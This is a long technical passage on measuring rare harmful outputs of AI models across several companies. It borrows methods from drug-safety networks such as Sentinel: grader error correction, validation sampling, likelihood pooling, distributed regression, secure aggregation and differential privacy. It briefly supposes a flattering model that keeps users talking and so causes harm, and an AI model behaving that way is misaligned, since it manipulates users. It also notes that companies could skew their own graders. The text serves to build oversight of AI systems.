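Sending every data partner the same grader would remove some of these differences, but the grader's accuracy could still depend on the records. In one Sentinel project, researchers built a model to recognise anaphylaxis from claims and doctors' notes in Kaiser Permanente's Washington region, then tested it in the Northwest region. *An Application of the Causal Roadmap in Two Safety Monitoring Case Studies* (Williamson, Wyss and colleagues, 2023) reports that at the same cutoff, the positive predictive value hardly changed, from 78.7% to 78.1%, but sensitivity fell from 65.8% to 55.6%. By the formula above, 1,000 flagged patients in the Northwest would mean about 1,405 real cases. Using Washington's accuracy figures would give 1,196, which is 15% too low.

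A later project did much worse at one of its two sites. In *Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing*, Williamson, Cronkite and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model ranks a real case above a false one. Guessing would score 50%. At Kaiser Permanente Washington, the models trained there on mentions in clinical text scored 87% to 93%. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, text-based models scored only 51% to 60%, and training them on Vanderbilt's own records didn't solve the problem. The team suspects the kind of text mattered, because the Washington notes came only from outpatient visits and messages. A grader developed on consumer chats might likewise do badly on an agent's log of commands and error messages.

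A grader's accuracy can also depend on which model's answers it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions from two models. The gap between its sensitivity and its false positive rate, $s - f$, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using a single correction for both models gave a confident but wrong result that the better model was worse.

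When a harm is rare, even a small difference between sites in the grader's false positive rate can distort the corrected estimates. Suppose partners A and B both have a true rate of 50 per 100,000, and the grader's sensitivity is 90% at both. Its false positive rate is 0.1% on A's traffic and 0.2% on B's. The grader will flag about 145 outputs per 100,000 at A and 245 at B. If the coordinating centre corrects both counts with A's error rates, it will report 50 per 100,000 for A and 161 for B.

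Researchers often have to assume that this problem is small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. It measured the classifier's accuracy on a set built around AI reviews, then applied the same correction to pairs of human reviews. The paper calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". An AI network could avoid that assumption by taking a validation sample at every site.

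Each site needs to correct each language and product separately, because otherwise a shift in traffic between them can look like a change in the model's behaviour. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.05% in English and 0.5% in all other languages. If the other languages grow from 10% to 20% of traffic, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.095% to 0.14%, which raises the measured harm rate by about 45 per 100,000 even if the model hasn't changed. Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group with its own sensitivity and specificity when these differ. The centre could then combine the corrected rates, weighted by each group's share of traffic.

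### Graders that change, and companies that grade themselves

Graders drift when their developers update them. Dobi and colleagues fix the model version where they can and test every update on gold sets. A network could also run the old and new graders on the same responses for a few weeks and publish both rates, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a new grader for a change in the outputs. Pinterest does something similar when it replaces the model that produces risk scores.

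A fixed test set needs difficult examples to detect grader drift. If a grader's false positive rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of wrong flags among 1,000 ordinary harmless responses rises from one to two, which nobody would notice. Harmless responses that the old grader nearly flagged should reveal the change much sooner, although they can't show the false positive rate in ordinary traffic.

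There is little evidence on whether a company's grader favours the company's own models. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a grader from the same company as Claude, one of the four models assessed. The grader's mistakes shifted the measured rate by 4.1 percentage points for Claude and by 3.9 in the same direction for the others, so there was no sign of favouritism. But the grader made only 24 errors, and whether an item appears in a catalogue is a factual question. Deciding whether a response encourages emotional dependence leaves much more room for a grader to favour its own style.

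The company's own choices are probably a bigger danger than bias in the grader. A company could choose a strict cutoff, which would make the grader miss more harmful outputs, and then overstate the grader's sensitivity. If it claimed a sensitivity of 90% when the real figure was 45%, the corrected rate would be half the true rate. The coordinating centre should therefore choose the grader and the cutoff, and people who don't work for the company should label the validation sample. The centre could also have a rival company's model grade a small part of the sample, if the data partner can run that model on its own machines.

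Partners that can't see a model's reasoning should return "could not assess" for any harm whose definition depends on that reasoning, because reporting zero would lower the combined rate.

### A shared test set and a sample from every site

A network would probably need two kinds of check. The following is a proposal, as no AI network has tried it.

The first check would be a shared test set. Experts would write or collect several thousand responses in each major language and for each type of product, without using any company's private records. Every partner would run the grader on this set to show whether it works the same way everywhere. The centre should keep part of the set secret so nobody can tune a grader to pass.

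The shared set could also give a rough estimate of sensitivity, which is the hardest quantity to measure in real traffic. If the grader flags 180 of 200 clearly harmful examples, its sensitivity on them is 90%, with a 95% range of about 85% to 94%. The grader may do worse on real conversations, which are longer and messier.

The second check would use each partner's own records. Williamson and colleagues did this in their 2026 anaphylaxis study by sampling difficult cases more heavily at each site, having trained staff read the charts, and weighting the results to represent everyone eligible. At an AI company, outside reviewers could read the sampled conversations on the company's premises, with identifying details removed. Three people should judge each response without seeing the grader's label. The recommender study showed reviewers the judge's verdict and acknowledges that this pulls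 their answers towards it.

Suppose a partner grades a million responses, and the reviewers have time to read 5,400 of them.

| Group | Responses | Read | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Just below the grader's cutoff | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50 |
| All others | 988,800 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 350 harmful responses, or 35 per 100,000. The grader appears to have caught 300 of these, a sensitivity of 86%. The partner could return these counts without sharing any text, as long as small groups' privacy is protected.

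The zero in the last row is the least certain part of the estimate. Finding no harmful responses in a sample of 3,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 1,000, which would mean almost 1,000 more harmful responses in that group and a true overall rate as high as about 134 per 100,000. If the grader also caught about 86% of the harmful examples in the shared test set, an estimate near 35 per 100,000 would be easier to believe. If it caught only half, the reviewers should read more of the responses it labeled safe.

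## Combine the results and limit what they reveal

Once the data partners have graded their records and corrected their counts, the coordinating centre combines the results. More detailed results let it answer harder questions, but they also reveal more about individual users and the companies.

### Add counts, then add tables

The simplest method is to add up the harmful responses from every partner and divide by their total number of responses. Averaging the partners' rates can give a very different answer. Suppose partner A serves 90 million responses with 2 harmful ones per 100,000, and partner B serves 10 million with 50 per 100,000. The average of the two rates is 26 per 100,000, but together they produced 6,800 harmful responses out of 100 million, or 6.8 per 100,000.

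A total doesn't show where the harm occurs. To show this, each partner can return a table with a separate count for every combination of product, language and other categories, and the centre can add the tables cell by cell. It can then calculate a rate for agents or for Spanish, or correct each language's rate for the grader's errors in that language. But the number of cells grows quickly. Three products, ten languages, four levels of tool access and three user groups make 360 cells, and 50 harmful outputs would leave at least 310 of them empty.

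### Combine comparisons when some partners have no events

Suppose five companies host the same model, and the network wants to know whether its new version produces fewer harmful outputs than the old one. Each company can compare the versions on its own records, adjust for differences between their users, and return a ratio of the two rates with a standard error. A standard meta-analysis averages the logarithms of these ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

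$$\log \hat R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \log R_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{\text{SE}_k^2}$$

Here $R_k$ is partner $k$'s ratio and $\text{SE}_k$ is the standard error of its logarithm. If a partner graded the same number of responses from each version and found $a$ harmful ones from the new version and $b$ from the old, then $\text{SE}^2 \approx 1/a + 1/b$. When $a$ is zero, the logarithm and the standard error are both infinite, so analysts typically leave that partner out.

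In this invented example, each partner has graded a million responses from each version.

| Partner | Harmful, old version | Harmful, new version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Total | 14 | 3 | 0.21 |

The standard method uses only partners 2 and 4. It gives a ratio of 0.60, with a 95% range of 0.14 to 2.5, so the new version might be worse than the old one. But this excludes the best evidence of improvement, since the other three partners found nine harmful outputs from the old version and none from the new. A common fix is to add half an event to both counts at those three partners, which gives a ratio of 0.34, still well above the 0.21 from the totals.

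Medical networks often have this problem. *Combining Cox Regressions Across a Heterogeneous Distributed Research Network* (Schuemie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of two epilepsy drugs that used ten databases covering over 300 million patients. About 350,000 patients took one of the drugs, but only 125 developed the side effect being studied, and several databases had no cases.

Their remedy is for each partner to send the shape of its likelihood, a curve that shows how well each possible ratio fits its data. A partner with no harmful outputs from the new version has no finite best estimate of the log ratio, but its curve still shows that a high ratio is implausible. The centre adds the logarithms of the curves:

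$$\log L(R) = \sum_k \log L_k(R)$$

For the five partners above, the combined curve peaks at 0.21, with a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.66, so the improvement is now fairly clear.

A partner can send the height of its curve at 1,000 points, covering ratios from 0.1 to 10. Alternatively, it can fit a formula and send three numbers:

$$\log f(\beta) = -\frac{(\beta-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{\gamma(\beta-\mu)}$$

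Here $\beta$ is the logarithm of the ratio, $\mu$ sets the position of the curve's peak, $\sigma$ its width and $\gamma$ its lopsidedness. When $\gamma = 0$, the curve is the ordinary bell curve that standard meta-analysis assumes.

In simulations, the bell-curve method became more biased as the two groups became more unequal in size, while the alternatives stayed almost unbiased. This matters for AI because developers often try a new model on a small share of traffic first, which makes the groups unequal.

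Schuemie and colleagues also had direct access to four American insurance databases, so they could check the methods against the pooled records. They compared the risk of acute liver injury on two antidepressants, amitriptyline and citalopram. The pooled records gave a hazard ratio (a comparison of how quickly events occur) of 1.59, with a range of 0.91 to 2.70. Standard meta-analysis gave 1.77, with a range of 1.01 to 3.11, a statistically significant difference that the pooled records did not show. The 1,000-point curves gave 1.59, with a range of 0.91 to 2.69.

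Schuemie and colleagues tested the method on Cox regression, which analyses the time until an event. They think it may also suit logistic and Poisson regression, which an AI network would probably use more often. But sharing the curve doesn't hide a small count. In a simple comparison like the one above, anyone with a few points on a partner's curve could work out both of that partner's counts.

### Fit one regression without moving the records

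Distributed regression methods fit a single model to all the partners' records instead of making separate estimates, and the partners share only sums. *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm* presents these methods as an alternative to meta-analysis, which can be biased or imprecise when events are rare.

*A distributed regression analysis application based on SAS software* (Her, Vilk and colleagues, 2018) describes how distributed regression works. For linear regression, each partner multiplies its variables together in pairs, adds up the products over all its records, and sends the resulting table to the centre. The centre adds the tables together and solves for the regression coefficients directly. With 23 variables, a partner's main table has 24 rows and 24 columns, however many records the partner has.

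Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a response is harmful, takes several rounds:

1. The centre sends every partner the same starting coefficients, $\beta$.
2. Each partner uses them to calculate $p_i$, the predicted probability that response $i$ is harmful.
3. It compares the predictions with the labels, $y_i$, and returns two sums over its own records. With $z_i$ as the list of variables for response $i$, these are

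$$g_k = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,z_i, \qquad A_k = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^{T}$$

4. The centre adds up the partners' sums and improves the coefficients:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta + \Big(\sum_k A_k\Big)^{-1}\sum_k g_k$$

5. It sends the new coefficients back, and everyone repeats the process until the coefficients barely change. One more round gives the standard errors.

The first sum, $g_k$, shows which way the predictions are wrong, and $A_k$ helps determine how far to move each coefficient. Because both are sums, adding them across partners gives exactly what the centre would calculate from the pooled records.

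Her, Malenfant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks*, using data from three Sentinel data partners on 5,452 patients who had one of two types of weight-loss surgery. For the test only, the partners also sent individual records without identifiers so the team could run the ordinary analysis on the pooled data.

| Regression | Outcome | Rounds | Total time |
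|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Change in body mass index | 2 | 441 seconds |
| Logistic | Lost at least 20% of weight within a year | 6 | 926 seconds |
| Cox | Time taken to lose 20% | 6 | 1,016 seconds |

The coefficients and standard errors matched those from the pooled analysis to within about $10^{-12}$, and every regression took less than 20 minutes. Automated file transfers took 89% of the time for each round, so larger data sets shouldn't slow the rounds down much.

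The test shows that the arithmetic works, but the outcome it used was common, since 77% of the patients lost 20% of their weight. Distributed regression can only be as good as the pooled analysis it reproduces. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable, so a model with 23 variables would need around 230 harmful outputs. A network that had found only 50 would have to use far fewer variables.

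Some newer methods need only one exchange of summaries, but the lead site must have individual records. In an AI network, the lead site would have to be one of the companies, and its rivals might object to sending it their summaries.

### When one combined rate means little

If every partner has counted the same thing, the combined rate is correct for their total traffic, but it may not match the rate of any actual product. In the example of partners A and B, the combined rate was 6.8 per 100,000, although A's rate was 2 and B's was 50. If B's traffic grew to 20 million responses and A's shrank to 80 million, the combined rate would rise to 11.6 even if neither model changed.

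Meta-analysts handle such differences in two ways. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that the true ratio is the same everywhere. A random-effects analysis lets each partner have its own true ratio and estimates both the average and the spread, $\tau$. The choice can change the estimate a lot. In another of Schuemie and colleagues' drug comparisons, the pooled records gave a ratio of 0.76 with a fixed effect and 0.63 with random effects.

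The spread between partners, $\tau$, helps show whether the average is useful. If $\tau$ is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, 95% of partners have true values within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one, and a combined figure seems reasonable. If $\tau$ is 1.5, the factor is 19, and the average is a poor estimate for any particular partner. $\tau$ is hard to estimate with few partners and few events.

Sites can differ even after adjustment. In the Sentinel test, patients at one partner had about twice the odds of losing 20% of their weight as similar patients at another. The test's regression included the data partner as a variable, which allows for different starting levels but assumes that the choice of surgery has the same effect everywhere. For AI, that assumption could hide important changes. If a new version halves harmful outputs in one company's chatbot and doubles them in another's agent,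 the combined ratio could be near 1.

The centre should publish separate rates when the partners' results point in opposite directions or when the combined rate depends largely on each partner's share of traffic. It shouldn't combine rates at all if the partners used different definitions or haven't corrected for differences between their graders. Differences between the partners' users are easier to deal with because analysts can adjust for some of them.

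### What summary results can reveal

One cell of a table might show a single severe self-harm response, given last Tuesday to an Icelandic speaker under 18. A parent or teacher might be able to guess who that was. Health researchers often protect people by hiding counts below a minimum. In the Sentinel regression test, the partners grouped patients' predicted values in bins of six before sharing them, which changed one measure of the model's accuracy only from 0.6592 to 0.6591.

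Hiding small counts is a much bigger problem when those counts are the subject of the study. Suppose ten partners each find three harmful outputs and hide any count from 1 to 5. The true total is 30, but the centre knows only that it is between 10 and 50.

Hidden cells can also be easy to recover. If a row totals 57 and its two visible cells contain 31 and 22, the hidden cell contains 4, so the partner has to hide a second cell or the total as well.

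Two queries can together reveal private information about one person, even when neither returns a small count. One query might count the users in a small town who received a harmful response and return 41. Another might make the same count but exclude users who joined on 3 March, and return 40. Anyone who knows that only one local user joined that day can infer that this person received a harmful response. The centre could refuse queries that nearly repeat earlier ones, but it can't check every possible combination.

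Regression summaries can also reveal individual data. If only one person at a partner has a rare attribute, the row for that attribute in the table of sums contains that person's values for all the other variables. Cox regression adds another risk, because a partner may have to share separate sums for each event time. *A distributed regression analysis application based on SAS software* (Vilk, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reduces this risk by giving each partner its own baseline, so that the partner can add up its sums across all event times before sharing them. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* divides time into intervals, which avoids sharing individual event times.

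Companies can also learn about each other from published totals. If a network has two partners, each can subtract its own count from the total to find the other's. With ten partners, a company learns only the sum of the other nine, unless some of them share their counts. The denominators are also sensitive, because they show how many responses each company serves.

### Add the counts without seeing them

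Sentinel's distributed regression depends on a "semitrusted" centre. The partners trust it with summaries but not individual records, and expect it not to pass one partner's results to another. AI companies might not trust any centre that much. Secure aggregation lets the centre learn a total without seeing each company's numbers.

In one version, each pair of partners agrees on a secret random number. One partner adds it to its count and the other subtracts it. Suppose A, B and C have counts of 12, 30 and 8. A and B choose 400, A and C choose 150, and B and C choose 700.

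| Partner | Calculation | Sends to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 + 400 + 150 | 562 |
| B | 30 − 400 + 700 | 330 |
| C | 8 − 150 − 700 | −842 |
| Total | | 50 |

The secret numbers cancel out, leaving the correct total of 50. Real systems use much larger random numbers and must handle partners dropping out. The network could then apply its small-cell rule only to the total. The ten partners with three harmful outputs each could report a total of 30 without revealing any partner's count.

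*Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2023) points out a basic weakness in the method. Someone who knows every input except one can subtract the known inputs from the total to find the last one.

It also makes dishonesty harder to detect. If A sends a count of 2 instead of 12, the total falls from 50 to 40. Partners should therefore keep their original counts for an independent auditor.

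Finally, the centre can no longer see whether the partners' rates differ too much to combine. The partners could also securely add up the squares of their rates, which would let the centre calculate the spread. But that would be unsafe with only three partners, because each could use the two totals to work out the other two rates, though not which company each rate belonged to.

### What differential privacy costs

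Differential privacy protects against subtraction by adding random noise to the results. It requires that, for any possible set of results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the analysis, including its noise, and $x$ and $x'$ are two sets of records that differ only in whether they include one particular user. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much that user can affect the results, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which can be zero for simple counts. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing the user's records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Cormode and Markov describe values of $\varepsilon$ below 1 as very strong privacy and values above 10 as very weak.

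If each user contributes at most one to a count, it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$. The effect on the total depends on who adds the noise. The table assumes that 50 of a million users received a harmful output and that $\varepsilon$ is 1.

| Where the noise goes | Standard deviation on the total | Whom users have to trust |
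|---|---|---|
| Once, on the combined total | 1.4 | Their AI company, and the centre or the secure aggregation |
| On each of ten partners' counts | 4.5 | Their AI company |
| On each user's own answer | 960 | Nobody |

The ten partners' noise partly cancels out when their counts are added, so the total noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \times 1.41 \approx 4.5$. A count of 50 already has a random error of about 7, and the noise increases that to about 8.4. This increase is small compared with the roughly 1,000 wrong flags per million responses in the earlier grader example.

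Partners can reduce the noise further by combining it with secure aggregation. Each partner adds a small share of noise, and the shares add up to the noise that a single count would need. Cormode and Markov call this distributed differential privacy, and it would bring the standard deviation of the noise down to about 1.4.

The last row of the table shows local differential privacy, in which users' devices add noise before anyone sees their answers. With $\varepsilon = 1$, each device reports the truth 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. If none of the million users had received a harmful output, about 268,941 devices would still report one. If 50 had, the expected number would be 268,964, which is 23 higher, but chance alone moves the number by about 443 either way. Correcting for the false reports roughly doubles both figures, to 50 and 960. To measure this rate to within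 about 20%, the network would need around 9 billion users.

Local noise would also give users of an ordinary chatbot little protection, because the company already has their conversations. It makes more sense for models that run on people's own devices.

Even the noise on partners' counts can become large. If one user could contribute up to 20 harmful responses, each partner would need 20 times as much noise, and the standard deviation on the total would be about 89. It is better to count affected users or to limit how many responses each user can contribute. Dividing the total into small groups also makes the noise large relative to each count. If the 50 events are divided among 25 groups, each group has an average of two events and noise with a standard deviation of 4.5.

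Repeated queries also weaken privacy protection. In the simplest accounting, 52 weekly counts with $\varepsilon = 1$ have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 52, which guarantees almost no privacy to someone who uses the chatbot every week. To keep the year's total at 1, each weekly count would need noise of about 230 across the ten partners. Better accounting can reduce the noise needed, but a network should still decide in advance which questions to use its limited privacy budget on.

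Noise adds the most error to counts that carry large weights. In the earlier validation example, reviewers read 3,000 of the 988,800 responses that the grader considered safe, so each harmful one they found would have represented about 330. Noise of 1.4 on that count becomes noise of about 470 on an estimate of 350 harmful responses. If nobody outside the partner knows which responses the reviewers read, less noise is needed, because the sampling itself provides some privacy.

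Differential privacy doesn't protect company secrets. If a company served 100 million responses, noise of 1.4 wouldn't hide that figure from its rivals, so the partners would still need secure aggregation or a centre they trusted.

### Check a grader without collecting the labels

The same tools can measure how well a classifier works when many holders each have some of the correct labels. Cormode and Markov, who worked at Meta, divide the classifier's scores into bands. Each holder reports how many positive and negative examples fall into each band, and a server adds up the counts. The server can then use the totals to estimate the classifier's accuracy, positive predictive value and sensitivity at any cutoff.

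They simulated this on three sets of synthetic data with 600,000 to a million examples each. With distributed noise and $\varepsilon = 1$, the estimates were typically within about 0.001 of the correct value. With local noise and a weaker privacy guarantee ($\varepsilon = 5$), they were within about 0.005. Good accuracy required more than 10,000 participants with distributed noise and more than 100,000 with local noise.

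But about half of the examples in those data sets were positive, and the simplified error bounds also assume roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses has a rate of 0.00001, which is a hundredth of the smaller error.

The method could still help measure a grader's sensitivity. Suppose the partners' validation samples contain 50 harmful responses, and the grader caught 45 of them. Distributed noise on the numbers caught and missed would add an error of about 2.6 percentage points to the estimated sensitivity of 90%. The sampling error is already about 4.2 points, so the noise is tolerable. However, the result would be an average across partners, so it shouldn't replace each partner's own correction.

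### Clio, Urania and newer systems

AI companies already have tools for studying conversations without showing them to analysts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool of the same name. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any with too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes each remaining cluster, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information.

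Clio recovered the topics of 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 real ones found no clusters with private data. But Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) concluded that layered protections like Clio's do not sufficiently protect user data. Outside auditors for Anthropic couldn't reidentify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors should have assumed a more capable adversary.

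Clio's clusters are a poor way to find rare harms, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. If the minimum cluster size is 50 and the sample contains 250,000 conversations, a behaviour must occur in at least 20 of every 100,000 to form its own cluster. A harm with a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would appear about nine times and be grouped into other clusters or discarded. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum size and the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This makes rare misuse easier to find but reduces privacy.

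Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and it can also report how often a model gives a particular answer about a conversation. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports using it on 250,000 conversations and finding requests that violated Anthropic's election policies in about 0.002% of them. If that percentage applies to the whole sample, that is about five conversations, with a 95% range of roughly two to twelve. The sample is too small to measure such a low rate well, and a few grader errors could account for all of it. The figure covers users' requests, not Claude's responses.

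The pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) is probably the closest an AI company has come to answering a distributed query. Three outside groups designed studies of Claude's usage, and Anthropic collected the data. Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. That is manageable for three studies, but a network that ran queries every week would need a faster review process.

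Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) has a formal privacy guarantee. It adds noise when it forms clusters and when it counts the conversations in each, and it skips any cluster whose noisy count is too small. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania selects the most common ones using another noisy count. A model then writes the summary from those keywords alone.

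This privacy substantially reduced topic coverage in an experiment on public chatbot conversations. At the weakest privacy setting, with a total $\varepsilon$ of about 17, Urania covered 72% of the topics that a version without formal privacy found. At the strongest setting, with a total $\varepsilon$ of about 5, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The lost topics probably include the rare ones. The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so someone who has 30 conversations gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

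Google has since used Urania on real prompts for making and editing images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) states that the summaries won't contain private details even if the keywords do. However, the guarantee is only that no single conversation can change the results much, so a private detail that many people mention, such as a rumour about a classmate, could still appear.

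*SHIP* (2026) presents a newer system and compares it with five methods that offer strict differential privacy, including Urania. The paper notes that existing methods mostly count each attribute separately. Separate counts would show how many responses were harmful and how many were in Spanish, but not how many were both. To measure a rare harm in Spanish, a network would need a noisy count of that combination. It can get one by adding up the partners' labels, without forming clusters.

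## Compare models and periods fairly

To report the rate for one service, a company needs a representative sample of the service's traffic and a corrected grader. The result describes what the service did, whoever was using it. To claim that one model is worse than another, or that a model has got worse since March, the company also needs the models or periods to have had comparable use, because some kinds of use lead to far more harmful outputs than others.

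### How the safer model can have the higher rate

In this invented example, people use two models for only two things.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per 100,000 responses, companion chat | 50 | 60 |
| Harmful outputs per 100,000 responses, coding | 5 | 6 |
| Companion chat's share of responses | 80% | 20% |
| Overall rate per 100,000 | 41 | 16.8 |
| Rate per 100,000 with an even mix of uses | 27.5 | 33 |

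Model A's overall rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 41, and model B's is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 6 = 16.8. B's rate is 20% higher for both uses, yet its overall rate is less than half of A's because most of its users are programmers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The bottom row removes the difference in use by direct standardisation, which applies the same mix to both models:

$$R_{\text{std}} = \sum_u w_u\, r_u$$

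Here $r_u$ is a model's rate in use $u$, and $w_u$ is that use's share of the standard mix. A coordinating centre could calculate this from the tables of counts that partners already return, without a new query.

In this example B comes out 20% worse whatever the standard mix is, but in other cases the mix can change which model looks worse. If B's coding rate were 3 instead of 6, B would still look worse with an even mix (31.5 against 27.5) but better with 10% companion chat (8.7 against 9.5). The centre should therefore fix the mix before it sees the results, and publish the separate rates too.

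Real models differ this much in how people use them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models there, while role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's. These are shares of tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and programming prompts are long, so coding's share of responses is probably smaller. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so the mix on Claude's own app will be different.

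The mix also changes over time. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late 2025. If companion chat made up the rest, raising coding's share from 11% to 50% would lower model A's overall rate from 45 to 27.5 per 100,000.

Standardisation fails if a model has no traffic in one of the categories, because that category has no rate to weight. It also can't remove differences within a category. "Companion chat" might mean adults writing fantasy stories on one service and lonely teenagers on another.

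Analysts can also adjust for too much. Suppose a flattering model keeps people talking longer, and long conversations more often contain harmful outputs. Adjusting for conversation length would then hide some of the harm the flattery causes. It is safer to adjust for things settled before the model replied, such as the type of product or the user's age group.

The figure of 41 is still the right one for some purposes. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors may care most about which service produces the most harmful outputs, whatever the reason.

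### Risky users choose permissive models

The hardest differences to remove are those that lead people to choose one product over another. In medicine, this problem usually takes the form of confounding by indication. Madigan, Stang and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies*, say this occurs when the reason for giving a drug is also a risk factor for the outcome. For example, people take proton pump inhibitors for stomach symptoms that can also be signs of bleeding, so the drugs may appear to cause bleeding. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of antidepressants. Severe depression makes both a prescription and suicidal thoughts more likely, so the drug can appear to cause those thoughts.

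Moride, Ducruet and colleagues (2005), in *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, measured how strongly doctors in Quebec steered certain patients toward COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that are gentler on the stomach than older ones. They studied prescriptions from 2000, soon after the province's public drug plan began to pay for these drugs. Patients aged 75 or over had 4.2 times the odds of receiving a COX-2 inhibitor, compared with patients under 55. Older people are also more prone to stomach bleeding, so a raw comparison would make the gentler drugs look more dangerous than they are.

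AI users mostly choose their own models, and the bias may often go the other way. Someone who wants help with a crime, or sexual content that most models refuse to write, has a reason to look for a permissive model. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that lighter content filters partly explain why role-play makes up about half of open-weight model use. A permissive model would then have a high rate of harmful outputs partly because it complies more often and partly because it receives more requests that it should refuse, so the raw comparison would exaggerate a real difference. But a model with a reputation for being kind and careful might attract people in distress and, like the COX-2 inhibitors, look worse than it is.

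This sorting can change suddenly. *Propensity Score Estimation to Address Calendar Time-Specific Channeling in Comparative Effectiveness Research* points out that after the FDA warns about one drug in a class, doctors may steer high-risk patients away from it. Similarly, if one AI company made its model stricter, some of the users who objected would probably move to a rival. The first company's rate would then fall by more than the change to its model alone would cause, and the rival's would rise even though its model hadn't changed.

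### Compare similar users

Drug-safety researchers have several study designs for dealing with confounding. Using them on AI logs is a proposal, except where a source below shows it has been done.

A new-user design follows people from the day they start a drug, after a period (often a year) without it. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for this design with hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies had suggested that the treatment protected women's hearts after menopause, but a randomised trial found more cardiovascular events among women who started it. One commonly cited reason is that the earlier studies compared time on the treatment with time off it, instead of following women from when they started. Patients who react badly tend to stop early, so long-term users are the ones who tolerate the drug. Epidemiologists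 call this the depletion of susceptibles.

The loss of high-risk users could also make an old AI model look safer than a new one. Suppose 10% of new users get harmful responses at a rate of 100 per 100,000, and the rate for everyone else is 5. The overall rate is 14.5. If half of the high-risk users leave in the first month, it falls to 10. An established model would then have a rate almost a third lower than an identical one launched this week. To avoid this, analysts could compare people who started using each model in the same month and count from their first conversation.

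A new-user design fails if the company can't tell who is new. A new account may belong to someone who has used a rival's chatbot for years, or who has just opened a second account. The design also reduces the sample, and a study of people's first few weeks would miss harms that take months to develop, such as emotional dependence. A variant called the prevalent new-user design compares people who move from an old model to a new one with similar people who stay on the old one.

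An active comparator is another treatment for the same condition. Comparing a drug's users with people who take nothing mixes up the effects of the drug and the disease, while comparing users of two drugs for the same disease makes the patients more alike from the start. For AI, this means comparing one companion app with another, or one coding agent with another. The comparison shows only which is worse, so two equally harmful companion apps would both look fine. Madigan and colleagues warn that results can be very sensitive to the choice of comparator, and a company could choose a notoriously bad rival. Some products may have no real equivalent.

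Propensity scores are useful when there are too many differences for a simple table. The score is the probability that someone with characteristics $x$ would be using model A and not model B:

$$e(x) = \Pr(\text{model A} \mid x)$$

One way to use it is to weight each of A's responses by $1/e(x)$ and each of B's by $1/(1-e(x))$. Responses that are unusual for a model then count for more. Suppose models A and B from the first example each produce a million responses. A produces 80% of the companion responses and 20% of the coding responses, so $e(x)$ is 0.8 for companion chat and 0.2 for coding.

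| | Responses | Harmful | Weight | Weighted responses | Weighted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, companion chat | 800,000 | 400 | 1.25 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| A, coding | 200,000 | 10 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| B, companion chat | 200,000 | 120 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 600 |
| B, coding | 800,000 | 48 | 1.25 | 1,000,000 | 60 |

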